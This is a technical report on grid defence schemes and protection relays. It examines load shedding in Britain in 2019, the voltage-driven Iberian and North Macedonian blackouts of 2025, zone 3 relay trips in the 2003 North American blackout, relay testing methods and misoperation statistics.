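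Ofgem disagrees that better delivery from the reserves would have prevented load shedding, though its report gives no simulation to support this. The Strathclyde result is more persuasive for full delivery, but the operator assumed only 90 percent, which would have supplied roughly 125 MW more than the reserves actually did. That is close to the second scenario in the table, where the frequency stayed only 0.07 hertz above the threshold. This margin is too small to tell whether 90 percent delivery would have prevented load shedding.

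### Whether the scheme worked

National Grid ESO concluded that load shedding "worked largely as expected". The preprint *What does the power outage on 9 August 2019 tell us* also finds that the power system responded as designed, but warns that grid operators can no longer treat distributed generation as negative load. These favourable conclusions have some support, since the frequency stopped falling and no second stage was needed.

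But the shortfall at that moment was small. It must have been less than about 350 MW, because relief of that size turned the fall in frequency into a rise. In the Strathclyde simulation, extra generation also began to ramp up about 80 seconds after the strike, which helped keep the frequency above the threshold when the last gas turbine stopped.

A larger emergency would need the later stages. The nine stages run from 48.8 down to 47.8 hertz and should together shed 60 percent of load, according to the network company Western Power Distribution's guide, *Low Frequency Demand Disconnection*. On 9 August, only about 39 percent of the disconnected load relieved the grid. At that rate, all nine stages would provide relief equal to about 24 percent of load, slightly less than the shortfall in the North American simulation test. This estimate is rough because it uses the ratio from one afternoon,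 and the ratio could be lower on a sunnier or windier day.

The event therefore shows that the first stage could correct a small remaining shortfall, but it is poor evidence that the whole scheme would correct a large one. The missing 550 MW is a reason to doubt that it would.

### Feeders that export power

South Australia has a more extreme version of the same weakness. On a mild, sunny day, rooftop solar can supply most of the state's load, which leaves little grid demand to shed. Some feeders send power back to the grid, so disconnecting them would deepen the shortfall.

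The state's network company, SA Power Networks, has responded with "dynamic arming", which disarms a feeder's relay while the feeder exports power and rearms it when the feeder consumes power. Suppose one feeder draws 6 MW, another draws 1 MW and a third exports 3 MW. Shedding all three relieves the grid by 4 MW, while shedding only the first two relieves it by 7 MW. Dynamic arming prevents the relays from disconnecting feeders that are exporting, but it doesn't increase the load available to shed at midday. The feeder that draws 1 MW may serve as many customers as the one that draws 6 MW, and disconnecting it cuts them all off for only 1 MW of relief.

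Britain has studied similar changes. After the outage, WSP, Cornwall Insight and Complete Strategy examined alternative designs for the grid operator and a network company. From 2021 to 2023, Electricity North West's *ENWL027* project worked on shedding load from smaller substations. In February 2025 another network company, National Grid Electricity Distribution, proposed moving the relays to lower voltages, where they could avoid disconnecting distributed generation and essential services. The notes of NESO's *Grid Code Development Forum* (2025) record some support, a few objections, and a suggestion to make the relays respond to the direction of power flow, as in South Australia. They also record a warning that hospitals often use little power and could be hard to isolate.

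The small generators' trip settings that enlarged the 2019 loss have been changing. By July 2020, a national programme had upgraded almost 8,000 MW of the estimated 11,000 MW of small generators at risk. Partly because of this work, the grid can now tolerate a faster fall in frequency. In 2025 NESO proposed lowering the minimum energy stored in rotating machines from 120 to 102 gigawatt-seconds and buying 200 MW more fast reserve. At the new minimum, a loss of 1,000 MW would make the frequency fall at about 0.25 hertz per second, twice the old trip setting.

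Keith Bell, who co-authored the Strathclyde simulation, reviewed the proposal for Ofgem. In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions* (Bell, 2026), he broadly accepts that Britain can run with less inertia, which NESO expects to save £96 million a year. But he calls the lack of a clear assessment of load shedding "regrettable", and questions whether the scheme could still prevent a collapse on a grid with low inertia and so much distributed generation. He asks NESO to publish what the latest review of load shedding found and whether its recommended changes were made, and to lead an industry-wide update during 2026.

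## Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025: an emergency the defence plan was not built for

On 28 April 2025, load shedding in Spain and Portugal worked as designed, but both countries still lost power. Generators were tripping because the voltage was too high, and disconnecting customers does not lower it. In Britain in 2019, by contrast, the frequency recovered even though load shedding gave less relief than planned.

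The blackout came at 12:33 on a mild, sunny Monday and cut power to more than 50 million people. Spain lost all 25,638 MW of its load and Portugal all 5,900 MW, according to the trade publication Digital Substation. Restoration took up to 12 hours in Portugal and 16 hours in parts of Spain.

### The half hour before

At 12:03, power and voltage on the Spanish grid began to swing about 0.6 times a second, and this lasted nearly five minutes. Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025), the Spanish grid operator's own account, identifies a malfunction inside one solar plant as the likely source. A slower swing, of a kind familiar across the European grid, followed at 12:19.

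Operators in Spain and France followed an agreed protocol to damp the swings. They connected more transmission lines, cut Spain's exports, and set the direct-current link to France to export a constant 1,000 MW. This worked, but it left many lines carrying less power, which raised the voltage. Staff had also disconnected some shunt reactors, the coils that absorb surplus reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings. They started to reconnect reactors at 12:22, but ENTSO-E's expert panel found that only about 58 percent of the reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. Red Eléctrica also called up a gas-fired plant in the south to help control the voltage, but it would not have been ready until 14:00.

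From 12:32:00 the voltage climbed steadily for almost a minute. Large renewable plants cut their output by about 500 MW, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, an account of the panel's final report. Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar plants ramped down or disconnected for unknown reasons. The net load of local networks rose by 317 MW, partly because rooftop solar panels were disconnecting.

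### From the first large trip to blackout

The table combines the timings and losses of ENTSO-E's panel with Red Eléctrica's measurements.

| Time | Event | Generation lost so far (MW) | Voltage or frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips (355 MW) | 355 | Below 418 kV before the trip, 424 kV after |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants trip at two substations near Badajoz (727 MW) | 1,082 | About 435 kV |
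| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants trip in five provinces (928 MW) | 2,010 | Voltage still rising |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | More than 2,010 | Frequency falling |
| Next two seconds | Load shedding starts with pumps, then customers | Rising | 49.5 hertz, then 49.3 and 49.0 |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France open | Rising | 48.46 hertz |
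| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France opens and the grid collapses | All | Below 47.8 hertz |
| 12:33:27 | Blackout | All | Below 1 kV |

Investigators are less sure of the size of the third loss than the table suggests. Red Eléctrica could attribute only 834 MW to particular plants, but it estimated from how fast the frequency fell that about 1,150 MW had been lost. Some of the difference probably came from plants too small for the operator to see.

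### How each trip led to the next

Spain required its conventional power stations to adjust their reactive power to the voltage. Most renewable plants instead ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to the power they produced. For example, a solar plant that absorbs 30 Mvar (the unit of reactive power) while producing 100 MW would absorb only 15 Mvar if it cut its output to 50 MW, however high the voltage was. The cuts in output before 12:32:57 therefore raised the voltage when it was already rising.

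When a plant trips, it immediately stops absorbing reactive power. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 Mvar, and the voltage there jumped by at least 6 kV when they disconnected. Losing their generation also reduced the flow of power from the south towards France, so the lines along the way absorbed less reactive power too. Both effects raised the voltage, which tripped more plants.

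The frequency barely moved at first, because the rest of Europe made up the missing power. Spain was sending about 450 MW to France just before the Granada trip, but by 12:33:19.6 it was importing 3,807 MW. Spain and Portugal had passed the limit on how much power can flow between two parts of a grid before their generators stop turning in step. Protection relays then opened the lines to France, as they should, which kept the collapse from spreading.

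The panel's simulations show that more reactive power in reserve could have prevented the cascade. More inertia would not have helped, as the simulations quoted by UKERC show Spain and Portugal losing synchronism with the rest of Europe "even with significantly higher inertia values".

### Why load shedding could not stop it

Load-shedding relays measure frequency. For about 22 seconds after the Granada trip, they had almost nothing to respond to, although more than 2,000 MW of generation disconnected in that time. Load shedding began only about four seconds before the collapse.

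At 49.5 hertz, the relays disconnected about 2,000 MW of pumps that fill hydroelectric reservoirs, and at 49.3 hertz another 588 MW. From 49 hertz, they disconnected 1,402 MW of large industrial customers, as well as homes and businesses on local networks. Excluding the local networks, the relays disconnected almost 4,000 MW within seconds. But a gas-fired plant near Valencia had tripped at 49.5 hertz, at an ordinary voltage of 419.6 kV, and other plants kept tripping. The direct-current link, still set to constant power, continued to export 1,000 MW to France, which offset a quarter of the disconnected load.

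Load shedding also works against voltage control. A simplified formula gives the surplus reactive power of a transmission line:

**Q = (B × V²) − (X × I²)**

V is the voltage, I is the current, and B and X are constants that depend on the line. For example, a line that both supplies and absorbs 60 Mvar has no surplus. If load shedding cuts the current by 30 percent, the line absorbs only 29 Mvar, and the surplus of 31 Mvar pushes the voltage up. The reactive power the line supplies grows with the square of the voltage, so a 5 percent rise in voltage adds another 6 Mvar. The disconnected customers' motors and transformers also stop absorbing reactive power.

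When a grid has both high voltage and falling frequency, its operator must shed load to restore the frequency, but doing so raises the voltage further and may trip more generators. The frequency will then keep falling if those generators were producing more than the shed customers were using. EPRI points out that tripping generators does not help either, since that also raises the voltage.

It is uncertain how much harm load shedding did on 28 April. Red Eléctrica states that it raised the voltage and spread the problem to the northern half of Spain, where fewer plants had tripped. The Spanish government's committee says only that it may have contributed, and EPRI describes the effect only as a general tendency. Load shedding began after the cascade had started, when the grid could probably no longer be saved.

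### A margin of 5 kilovolts or less

Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV grids between 380 and 420 kV. Spain allowed up to 435 kV but required generators to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. At the top of the permitted range, the voltage was therefore only 5 kV below the limit above which some plants could disconnect, and already at that limit for others.

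Instruments are not accurate enough for such a narrow margin. To allow for measuring errors, Red Eléctrica advises plant owners to set their protection above the voltage their plants must withstand, typically by more than 2 percent. Two percent of 435 kV is almost 9 kV, which is more than the gap between the highest permitted voltage and the highest voltage that newer plants had to withstand for an hour.

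The voltage limits for generators are minimum requirements. A plant that must withstand 440 kV for an hour does not have to trip at 441 kV, and newer plants must ride through brief peaks of up to 480 kV. The panel found that some owners had set their protection to trip below the required voltage, and that some plants tripped with no delay to let a short spike pass. One solar plant in Cáceres disconnected at a voltage that, by its owner's figures, it should have withstood for at least an hour.

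These wrong settings are hard to find by testing the relay alone. A technician who feeds a rising voltage into a relay set too low will see it trip at the voltage its owner set, and will pass it unless someone compares the setting with the grid's rules.

Where the voltage is measured also matters. Many Spanish renewable plants share a collector substation, which gathers their output at 220 kV before a transformer raises it to 400 kV. Red Eléctrica infers that several of these transformers were still adjusted for the earlier low voltages. When the voltage rose quickly, it could become too high on the plants' side while staying acceptable on the grid's side. A relay on the plants' side may have been protecting its equipment correctly, even though the grid operator counted the trip as improper.

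### Where the four investigations disagree

The Spanish government's Comité de Análisis published its report in June 2025, and Red Eléctrica published its own a day later. Modern Power Systems, a trade magazine, summarised the committee's findings. EPRI's review and the final report of ENTSO-E's panel followed in 2026.

| Investigation | Who carried it out | Main explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ENTSO-E | 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by two from unaffected countries | Many interacting factors, above all ineffective voltage control |
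| Comité de Análisis | The Spanish government | Too little voltage control, plants that did not respond, and some improper trips |
| Red Eléctrica | Spain's grid operator | Power stations that broke the voltage-control rules, and plants that tripped improperly |
| EPRI | A research institute paid by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa | Long-standing voltage problems, few fast-acting resources, and heavy use of manual switching |

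All four accounts agree that voltage control failed and that generators then disconnected in a chain reaction. They disagree mainly about responsibility. Red Eléctrica, which had decided which power stations should run that day to control the voltage, blames the generators in its account. Iberdrola and Endesa, which own generators, paid for a review that focuses on how the grid was planned and run.

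One dispute is whether Red Eléctrica had scheduled enough power stations. The government committee found that ten plants able to regulate voltage were scheduled for 28 April, and that the number that ran was the lowest of the year to that point. EPRI adds that one generator had dropped out the night before and nobody replaced it. Red Eléctrica replies in a press release, *The SO presents its report* (2025), that it had made the usual calculations, assuming that every plant would obey the rules.

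Red Eléctrica reports that most of the conventional plants absorbed less reactive power than they should have, and the government committee found that some were producing it. EPRI questions whether the reference values used to judge the plants accounted for the limits of particular units, such as nuclear ones. ENTSO-E's panel confirms that some power stations did not meet the required values, but also found that the rules did not specify how fast a plant had to respond and set no financial penalty for missing the values. An operator that relies on full compliance with such rules has little protection when plants fall short.

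The investigators also disagree about the state of the grid that morning. Red Eléctrica found nothing significant before noon. EPRI describes voltages in the emergency range at several places and a large customer that disconnected because of overvoltage at about 10:30. They may disagree partly because they use different limits, since 425 kV is above the common European limit but was allowed under Spain's.

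The voltage at the Badajoz trips is in dispute. Red Eléctrica says it was within limits, although it had no high-resolution measurements from the two substations. According to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*, the panel's first report gave 435.4 kV at the first of these trips, just above the 435 kV limit, with a warning that the loss of generation may already have affected the reading. The evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether the plants tripped too early.

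ENTSO-E's panel gives the most balanced account, because it faults both the plants and the rules Spain set for them. People from the Austrian and Hungarian grid operators led the panel, but it was not wholly independent, since its members included experts from Red Eléctrica and the Spanish regulator.

### The emergency that nobody had tested for

The panel found that the load-shedding schemes in both countries met their requirements. Red Eléctrica confirms this for the transmission grid but lacks the data to judge local networks. Spain's scheme was the wrong defence even if every relay on those networks worked perfectly, because planners had designed it for an emergency in which a shortage of generation makes the frequency fall.

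A test built on the same assumption would probably not have revealed the problem. In the usual simulation, engineers decide beforehand how much generation to remove. In Spain, the loss of generation grew as the voltage rose, and load shedding could increase it further. North American planners check for overvoltage after load shedding, but their simulation also starts with a shortage. The ISO New England study came closer because its simulated load shedding caused more plants to trip.

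The tools that operators use every day have a similar gap. EPRI notes that they typically simulate only physical faults, and proposes adding other disturbances, such as an oscillation that engineers introduce on purpose. European rules for classifying incidents also exclude any overvoltage shorter than 30 seconds. *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a blog post that reproduces part of the panel's report, shows that the voltage in Spain was more than 10 percent above normal for 16 seconds, so the overvoltage that caused the blackout did not count as a violation.

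Red Eléctrica stresses that the event went far beyond the single loss that the N-1 rule covers, counting twelve failures, up to "N-12". The plants in Spain were all exposed to the same rising voltage, and each trip pushed it higher, so once the first few had tripped, the others were likely to follow. A study that takes failures one at a time, or treats them as independent, will badly underestimate the risk of such a chain. For example, if five plants each have a 1 percent chance of tripping in a given minute, treating them as independent gives a one in ten billion chance that all five trip in that minute.

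There had been warnings before the blackout, which ENTSO-E calls the first of its kind. EPRI describes years of overvoltages in Spain, with repeated disconnections of generators and customers. Six days before the blackout, high voltage disconnected industrial sites and railway equipment. According to testimony in Spain's Congress of Deputies, some of the power plants that tripped on that day, 22 April, tripped again in the first seconds of the cascade. Planners had enough evidence to simulate a fast rise in voltage that trips one plant after another, although they could not have predicted the exact sequence.

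### North Macedonia, three weeks later

High voltage also caused a blackout in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025. That collapse was much slower than the Iberian one, and a forecast had pointed to the danger.

The blackout happened on a spring night, when customers used little power and the transmission lines were lightly loaded. The country's 400 kV grid feeds power through large transformers to the 110 kV network, which supplies all customers. At 02:26 overvoltage protection tripped two of these transformers. Staff put both back into service within half an hour, but one tripped again at 02:59 and the other at 03:34, and attempts to reconnect them failed. The last connection between the two networks was lost at 04:59. The 110 kV network could not run on its own and collapsed, while the 400 kV grid stayed live throughout.

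About 79 percent of the country's load lost power, according to ENTSO-E's *18 May blackout in North Macedonia* (2025), and restoration was complete at 07:47. Operators had to open two lines to neighbouring countries before they could reconnect the transformers, because reactive power flowing in through those lines was keeping the voltage too high.

ENTSO-E's *Grid Incident in North Macedonia on 18 May 2025* (2026) reports that the regional centres that check grid security had declared the grid "N-1 secure" for that day. The declaration applied only to power flows. The same analysis had predicted that the voltage would exceed its limit at every 400 kV substation in the country. The grid operator, MEPSO, already knew about the problem from earlier nights in spring and autumn. It had adjusted the protection settings of its transformers and disconnected one line to keep the voltage down.

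North Macedonia's weakness was therefore different from Spain's. The analysis included high voltage, but a grid could break its voltage limits everywhere and still be labelled "secure". Adding a scenario to a test does little good if failing it has no consequences. Operators had two and a half hours between the first trip and the blackout, but not enough equipment to absorb the surplus reactive power.

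### What the panel recommends

ENTSO-E's panel wants grid operators to redesign their defence plans to detect and respond to fast voltage changes before the existing protection fails. This will be harder than adding another stage of load shedding. Red Eléctrica doubts that a protection system could isolate such an event, because the Iberian grid is densely interconnected and overvoltage relays in different places are hard to coordinate.

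The most practical defence is to absorb reactive power automatically. The panel recommends automatic switching of shunt reactors, which Spanish staff operated by hand. EPRI reports that France already switches about half of its reactors and capacitors automatically. In Sweden in 2022, automatic controls switched 35 such devices in quick succession during a seven-second fault, which helped prevent a collapse. EPRI also suggests ordering large batteries to charge at full power. As a last resort, an operator could cut off the part of the grid with the highest voltage, but EPRI considers this very risky.

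For load shedding, the panel recommends relays like those in South Australia, which do not disconnect a feeder while it is exporting power. It also wants operators to see the power flow on each feeder in real time and to hold regular defence drills with local network companies and power producers.

Other recommendations deal with the causes of the cascade. The panel recommends that Spain adopt the European limit of 420 kV, which would leave 15 to 20 kV between the permitted voltage and the point where plants may disconnect. It also wants renewable plants to adjust their reactive power to the voltage. PV Tech's *Over-voltage triggered Iberian blackout* reports that Spain had already changed its rules on 12 June 2025 to allow this. Finally, the panel wants grid operators to check generators' protection settings and investigate every unexpected trip in normal operation. This last measure is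 cheap and could have exposed the plants that tripped on 22 April.

The blackout also tested black start, in which a power station starts without any supply from the grid and then energises the lines around it. Attempts failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to restore these from neighbouring areas. Some units were hard to start, and uncontrolled solar and wind generation disturbed the small isolated grids that operators were trying to stabilise. The panel therefore recommends mandatory tests under realistic conditions at least every three years. A station would have to start by itself, run an isolated part of the grid and cope with different kinds of load, such as pumps and batteries. Operators and power producers would also train together at least every three years, and have backup communications that last 24 hours and do not depend on public networks.

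All of these recommendations are voluntary, and the panel has no mandate to check whether anyone carries them out.

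## Protection relays and the blackout of 14 August 2003

Some Spanish power plants tripped in April 2025 because their owners had set the protection wrongly. A relay can also do damage when it is set as engineers intended. On 14 August 2003, a relay in Ohio opened a heavily loaded line that had no fault on it. Within about seven minutes, some 50 million people in the United States and Canada had lost power.

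### How a distance relay works

A short circuit on a high-voltage line draws a large current, but how large depends on which generators are running nearby. A fixed current threshold is therefore an unreliable sign of a fault. Many lines have distance relays, which divide the voltage at one end of the line by the current flowing into it:

**Z = V / I**

The ratio of voltage to current, in ohms, is the apparent impedance. The voltage at a short circuit is close to zero, so the ratio equals the impedance of the wire between the relay and the fault. The wire's impedance is proportional to its length, so a low value means the fault is nearby.

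Engineers divide the range into zones. Take a 345 kV line with an impedance of 40 ohms, ending at a substation where a second line of 70 ohms begins. Typical settings would be:

| Zone | Reach (ohms) | Coverage | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 80 percent of the first line | None |
| 2 | 50 | All of the first line and the start of the second | About 0.3 seconds |
| 3 | 120 | Both lines, with a margin | About 1 second |

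Zone 1 stops short of the line's far end so that a small measuring error does not trip the line for a fault on the next one. Zone 3 backs up the second line's own relays and breakers in case they fail, and its delay gives them time to act first. Engineers set zone 3 to reach so far partly because current joining from other lines at the middle substation makes a fault beyond that substation look more distant than it is.

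The relay also measures an angle. On an alternating-current line the current usually peaks slightly later than the voltage, and engineers express this lag in degrees. It is about 80 degrees during a fault on a long line and usually 30 degrees or less when the line is carrying ordinary load. A common type, the mho relay, has its full reach at the fault angle and a shorter reach at other angles. It trips when:

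**Z < R × cos(80° − φ)**

R is the reach and φ is the measured angle. With a reach of 120 ohms, zone 3 trips below 77 ohms at 30 degrees and below 41 ohms at 10 degrees.

### How heavy load can look like a distant fault

The table applies this formula to four conditions on the example line. The voltage is from one conductor to ground, normally 199 kV on a 345 kV line.

| Condition | Voltage (kV) | Current (A) | Angle | Impedance (ohms) | Zone 3 limit (ohms) | Result |
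|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 199 | 1,000 | 10° | 199 | 41 | No trip |
| Heavy load | 189 | 2,000 | 20° | 95 | 60 | No trip |
| Overload, low voltage | 175 | 2,600 | 30° | 67 | 77 | Trip |
| Fault at the end of the second line | 165 | 1,500 | 80° | 110 | 120 | Trip |

When neighbouring lines fail, their power shifts to this line and its current rises. The extra current absorbs reactive power, so the voltage falls. Both changes lower the impedance. The line also has to carry more reactive power, which increases the angle and so extends the relay's reach. In the third row, the impedance equals the reach.

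The overload current is higher than the fault current, so a current threshold could not distinguish them. The one-second delay does not help either, because an overload can last many minutes.

### The Sammis-Star trip

The US-Canadian task force traced the start of the 2003 blackout to northern Ohio. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three 345 kV lines sagged into trees and tripped. Their power moved to smaller lines around Akron, which overloaded and tripped, and the voltage fell. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, so the local utility's operators did not realise how weak the grid had become.

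By then, the 345 kV line from the Sammis power station on the Ohio River to the Star substation was carrying more than its emergency rating. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay at Sammis measured an impedance inside its zone and opened the line, as it was designed to do. The task force found that the reactive power on the line was almost ten times higher than earlier in the day, but it found no short circuit or major power swing at that moment.

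After the Sammis-Star line opened, power surged towards Cleveland by other routes, and more long-reaching relays tripped on the resulting overloads. By 16:13 the cascade had blacked out parts of eight US states and Ontario.

A bench test would not have revealed the problem, just as it would not have revealed the wrong settings in Spain. The relay's reach was too long for so much current at so low a voltage. If the relay had not tripped the line, the line would have kept heating and sagging, but operators might have had time to disconnect customers around Cleveland and Akron. They might still not have done so, because their alarms were not working.

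### From one event to a standing test

After the blackout, NERC told utilities to review their zone 3 relays. It later made the check permanent in *Standard PRC-023-1* (2008), which its board approved on 12 February 2008. The US regulator, FERC, proposed to adopt the standard in its *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* (2009) and did so in 2010.

Owners can choose among 13 criteria for each end of a line. Under the first, a relay must not trip at or below 150 percent of the line's highest seasonal rating, the current the line can carry for about four hours. Owners must evaluate their relays at 85 percent of normal voltage and an angle of 30 degrees. Later versions of the standard keep these values.

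Suppose the example line has a rating of 2,000 amperes. The impedance at the test condition is:

**(0.85 × 199,200) / (1.5 × 2,000) = 56 ohms**

At 30 degrees the example relay trips below 77 ohms, so it fails. Shortening its reach from 120 to 87 ohms would let it pass, but it would then miss faults near the end of the second line, 110 ohms away. This is the usual conflict between dependability and security. Many digital relays can avoid this conflict with a function called load encroachment, which blocks the trip when the angle is typical of load.

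The test requires only a calculation, so owners can apply it to thousands of relays without simulating a blackout or predicting which lines will fail first. But it checks only one combination of current, voltage and angle, and conditions in a real emergency can be much more severe.

In Wyoming on 13 November 2025, the utility PacifiCorp opened a 500 kV line for planned work. The voltage at one substation fell to 28 percent of normal in about a third of a second, according to WECC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026). A zone 1 relay then opened a second 500 kV line, and zone 1 relays opened 13 smaller lines in the next 0.3 seconds. About 250,000 customers lost power, some for up to 9.5 hours.

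WECC attributes these trips to the extremely low voltage and classes them as correct. On the example line, a current of 3,000 amperes at 28 percent of normal voltage gives an impedance of 19 ohms. Zone 1 trips below 21 ohms at 30 degrees, so it would open the line at once, even though the relay easily passes the loadability test. Keeping the lines closed would probably not have saved the area, which had too little reactive power to maintain the voltage.

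### How engineers test relays

Testing starts with the settings. An engineer calculates them from a computer model of the currents that would flow in a fault, then checks that the relays on neighbouring lines will operate in the right order. These calculations go out of date as power stations open and close. Under the NERC standard PRC-027-1, described in ReliabilityFirst's *RF Protection System Workshop Presentations August 2024* (2024), owners have two options. They can repeat the coordination study at least every six years, or compare fault currents with a baseline over the same interval and repeat the study where they have changed by 15 percent or more. (ReliabilityFirst oversees grid reliability in the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states, as WECC does in the West.)

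The usual bench test is called secondary injection because the technician's signals replace the output of the instrument transformers. These transformers reduce thousands of amperes on a live line to a few for the relay, and the test bypasses them and much of their wiring. Primary injection sends current through the main circuit, so it also checks those parts.

Engineers can also inject a recording of a real fault. ReliabilityFirst's *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026) include a case from the utility MATEP and the relay maker SEL, in which a fault inside a transformer's voltage-adjusting mechanism caused severe damage before the relay tripped. The engineers replayed the recording into a relay with a second, more sensitive protection element, which tripped four cycles, or 0.07 seconds, before the ordinary one. The real lead may have been larger, because the fault was already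 strong enough to trigger the sensitive element when the recording began.

Many lines have relays at both ends that exchange signals, and testing one end alone does not test the communication between them. In an end-to-end test, two crews use test sets synchronised by satellite clocks to inject matching fault signals at the same instant. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) recommends this method for relays that depend on communication, along with primary injection and written commissioning checklists.

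For more complicated conditions, engineers use a hardware-in-the-loop test, in which amplifiers raise the output of a real-time digital simulator to the levels the relay would receive in service. The simulated grid responds to each trip, so engineers can reproduce a slow overload like the one on Sammis-Star, or the failure of several lines in sequence, and see how relays on different lines affect one another.

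The modelled grid still has to resemble the real one. Relays need to distinguish faults from power swings, in which groups of generators speed up and slow down against each other. A fault changes the impedance almost instantly, while a swing changes it gradually, so many relays measure how long it takes to cross a set band. During a blackout in Brazil on 15 August 2023, the impedance crossed the band in less than half a cycle, and several relays failed to recognise the swing. Ricardo Abboud of SEL, who described the event at ReliabilityFirst's workshop, attributes the fast swings to low inertia on a grid with many inverters. SEL sells a relay with a newer detection method, so it has an interest in this explanation, but the physics is sound. A relay tested only on a modelled grid with high inertia could pass and still fail to recognise a fast swing on a real one.

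Commissioning is the final check before equipment enters service. Crews confirm that the right settings are in the right relay, that the wiring matches the drawings and that the relay can actually open its breaker. They often have to do this at the end of a late construction project. Wernette, in *MRO Publishes Updated White Papers on Protection System Misoperations*, warns that compressed schedules contribute to misoperations when crews cannot test a scheme fully. (MRO, the Midwest Reliability Organization, is another regional body.)

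After that, NERC's maintenance standard, PRC-005, allows up to six years between tests of relays that do not monitor themselves, and up to 12 years for digital relays that do. Self-monitoring can detect a failed component within seconds, but it cannot detect that an engineer chose the wrong reach.

### Hidden failures

Many hidden failures have no effect until a fault or a sudden change occurs elsewhere on the grid. They are dangerous because they can disconnect a second line just after the grid has lost the first.

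In a common scheme called directional comparison blocking, relays at both ends of a line are set to detect faults beyond the opposite end, so each must distinguish faults on the line from faults past it. If the far relay detects a fault behind it, outside the line, it sends a signal that blocks the near relay from tripping. If no signal arrives within a short delay, the near relay trips.

If the transmitter at the far end is broken, nothing happens while the grid has no faults. The scheme also still works for a fault on the line itself, because no blocking signal is needed. The defect matters only when a neighbouring line has a fault. The near relay then receives no blocking signal and opens a healthy line while other relays are opening the faulty one. This fits the finding reported by Wernette that misoperations in such schemes often accompany faults elsewhere, and that these misoperations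 are more likely to cause several outages than those that occur with no fault on the grid.

Maintenance can introduce hidden failures too. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025) lists test switches left open, wiring errors, settings loaded into the wrong relay, and grounding devices left on the equipment that carries signals between relays. In 2024, one such error stopped protection from disconnecting a generator during a 345 kV fault. This misoperation received the highest risk score of any in the region that year.

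A relay may have more than one hidden failure, and a utility may not find the first even after it has caused a trip. ReliabilityFirst warns that misoperations with unknown causes are likely to recur, and that staff often re-energise equipment quickly without a full diagnosis. In 2024, two facilities in its region had four misoperations each and another four had two each, for a total of 16 of the region's 133 misoperations.

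### How often relays misoperate

NERC requires owners to review every operation of their protection systems and to find and correct the cause of each misoperation, as its older *Standard PRC-004-3* already did. These reviews give North America an unusually large record of how protective devices behave in service. The table uses 2024 counts from NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025).

| Region | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
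|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast (NPCC) | 1,559 | 191 | 12.3% |
| Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic (ReliabilityFirst) | 1,843 | 134 | 7.3% |
| Upper Midwest and plains (MRO) | 3,107 | 191 | 6.1% |
| West (WECC) | 4,698 | 213 | 4.5% |
| Southeast (SERC) | 5,703 | 250 | 4.4% |
| Texas | 2,460 | 106 | 4.3% |
| All regions | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

The regional bodies' own counts differ slightly. WECC reports 214 misoperations and a rate of 4.55 percent, its lowest in five years. Teafatiller's *ReliabilityFirst 2024 Misoperation Performance and Improvement Opportunities* gives 133 misoperations in 1,843 operations, or 7.22 percent, down from more than 11 percent between 2016 and 2019.

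In the West, wrong settings caused 88 of the 214 misoperations, or 41 percent. That was 60 percent more than in 2023 and the most in five years, even though the overall rate fell. Human error, which also includes mistakes in logic, design and maintenance, caused 57 percent. Every misoperation from wrong settings, logic or design involved a digital relay. WECC suggests that engineers are still unfamiliar with new models and that experienced staff have left, but notes that digital relays are now so common that they would account for most of the misoperations anyway.

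In the ReliabilityFirst region, by contrast, failed relays caused the most misoperations in 2024, with 29 cases against 23 for wrong settings. Wrong settings have since become the most common cause there too, and total misoperations rose in 2025, according to ReliabilityFirst's 2026 workshop.

The misoperation rate is easy to misread because it depends on how often relays operate as well as how often they go wrong. The western rate fell to a record low of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025 because there were many operations, and WECC points out that other quarters had fewer misoperations. In the Northeast, the rate rose in 2024 as operations fell and misoperations increased, partly because of flooding and a change in how one company reported.

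Most misoperations are unnecessary trips, so the misoperation rate also doesn't measure the chance that a relay will fail to clear a fault. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, or 4.3 percent. Only six of these, about 0.5 percent of operations, were slow trips or failures to trip during a fault. WECC considers these more serious because the fault lasts longer and relays further away have to clear it.

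NERC's 2026 State of Reliability, published on 24 June, found that the grid remained reliable in 2025 but that the margin for error was shrinking, according to the American Public Power Association (2026). NERC plans to publish the first of a series of annual reports on misoperations by the end of the year, to help protection engineers learn from individual events (NERC, 2026).

### When one misoperation matters

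Most misoperations do little harm by themselves. Under the N-1 rule, the grid should cope with the loss of any one line, whether lightning or a faulty relay caused it. In the West, 86 percent of misoperations in 2024 were on equipment below 300 kV, which generally matters less to the whole grid's stability.

The national figures support this view up to a point. The great majority of the 1,085 misoperations in 2024 led to no transmission-related event serious enough for NERC to analyse, even allowing for events that involved several. But 34 of the year's 60 such events (57 percent) involved at least one misoperation. Part of that overlap follows from NERC's definitions, because the loss of three or more pieces of equipment contrary to the grid's design counts as an event.

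The argument is weaker during a cascade, when many relays have to act in a short time. In Wyoming, 33 transmission lines tripped within six seconds. If each of the 33 operations independently had the average 5.6 percent chance of being a misoperation, the chance of at least one would be about 85 percent. The true risk could be higher, because low voltage and high current affect many relays at once and expose hidden failures that ordinary faults do not. By then the grid has also used up the spare capacity that makes a single unnecessary trip harmless.

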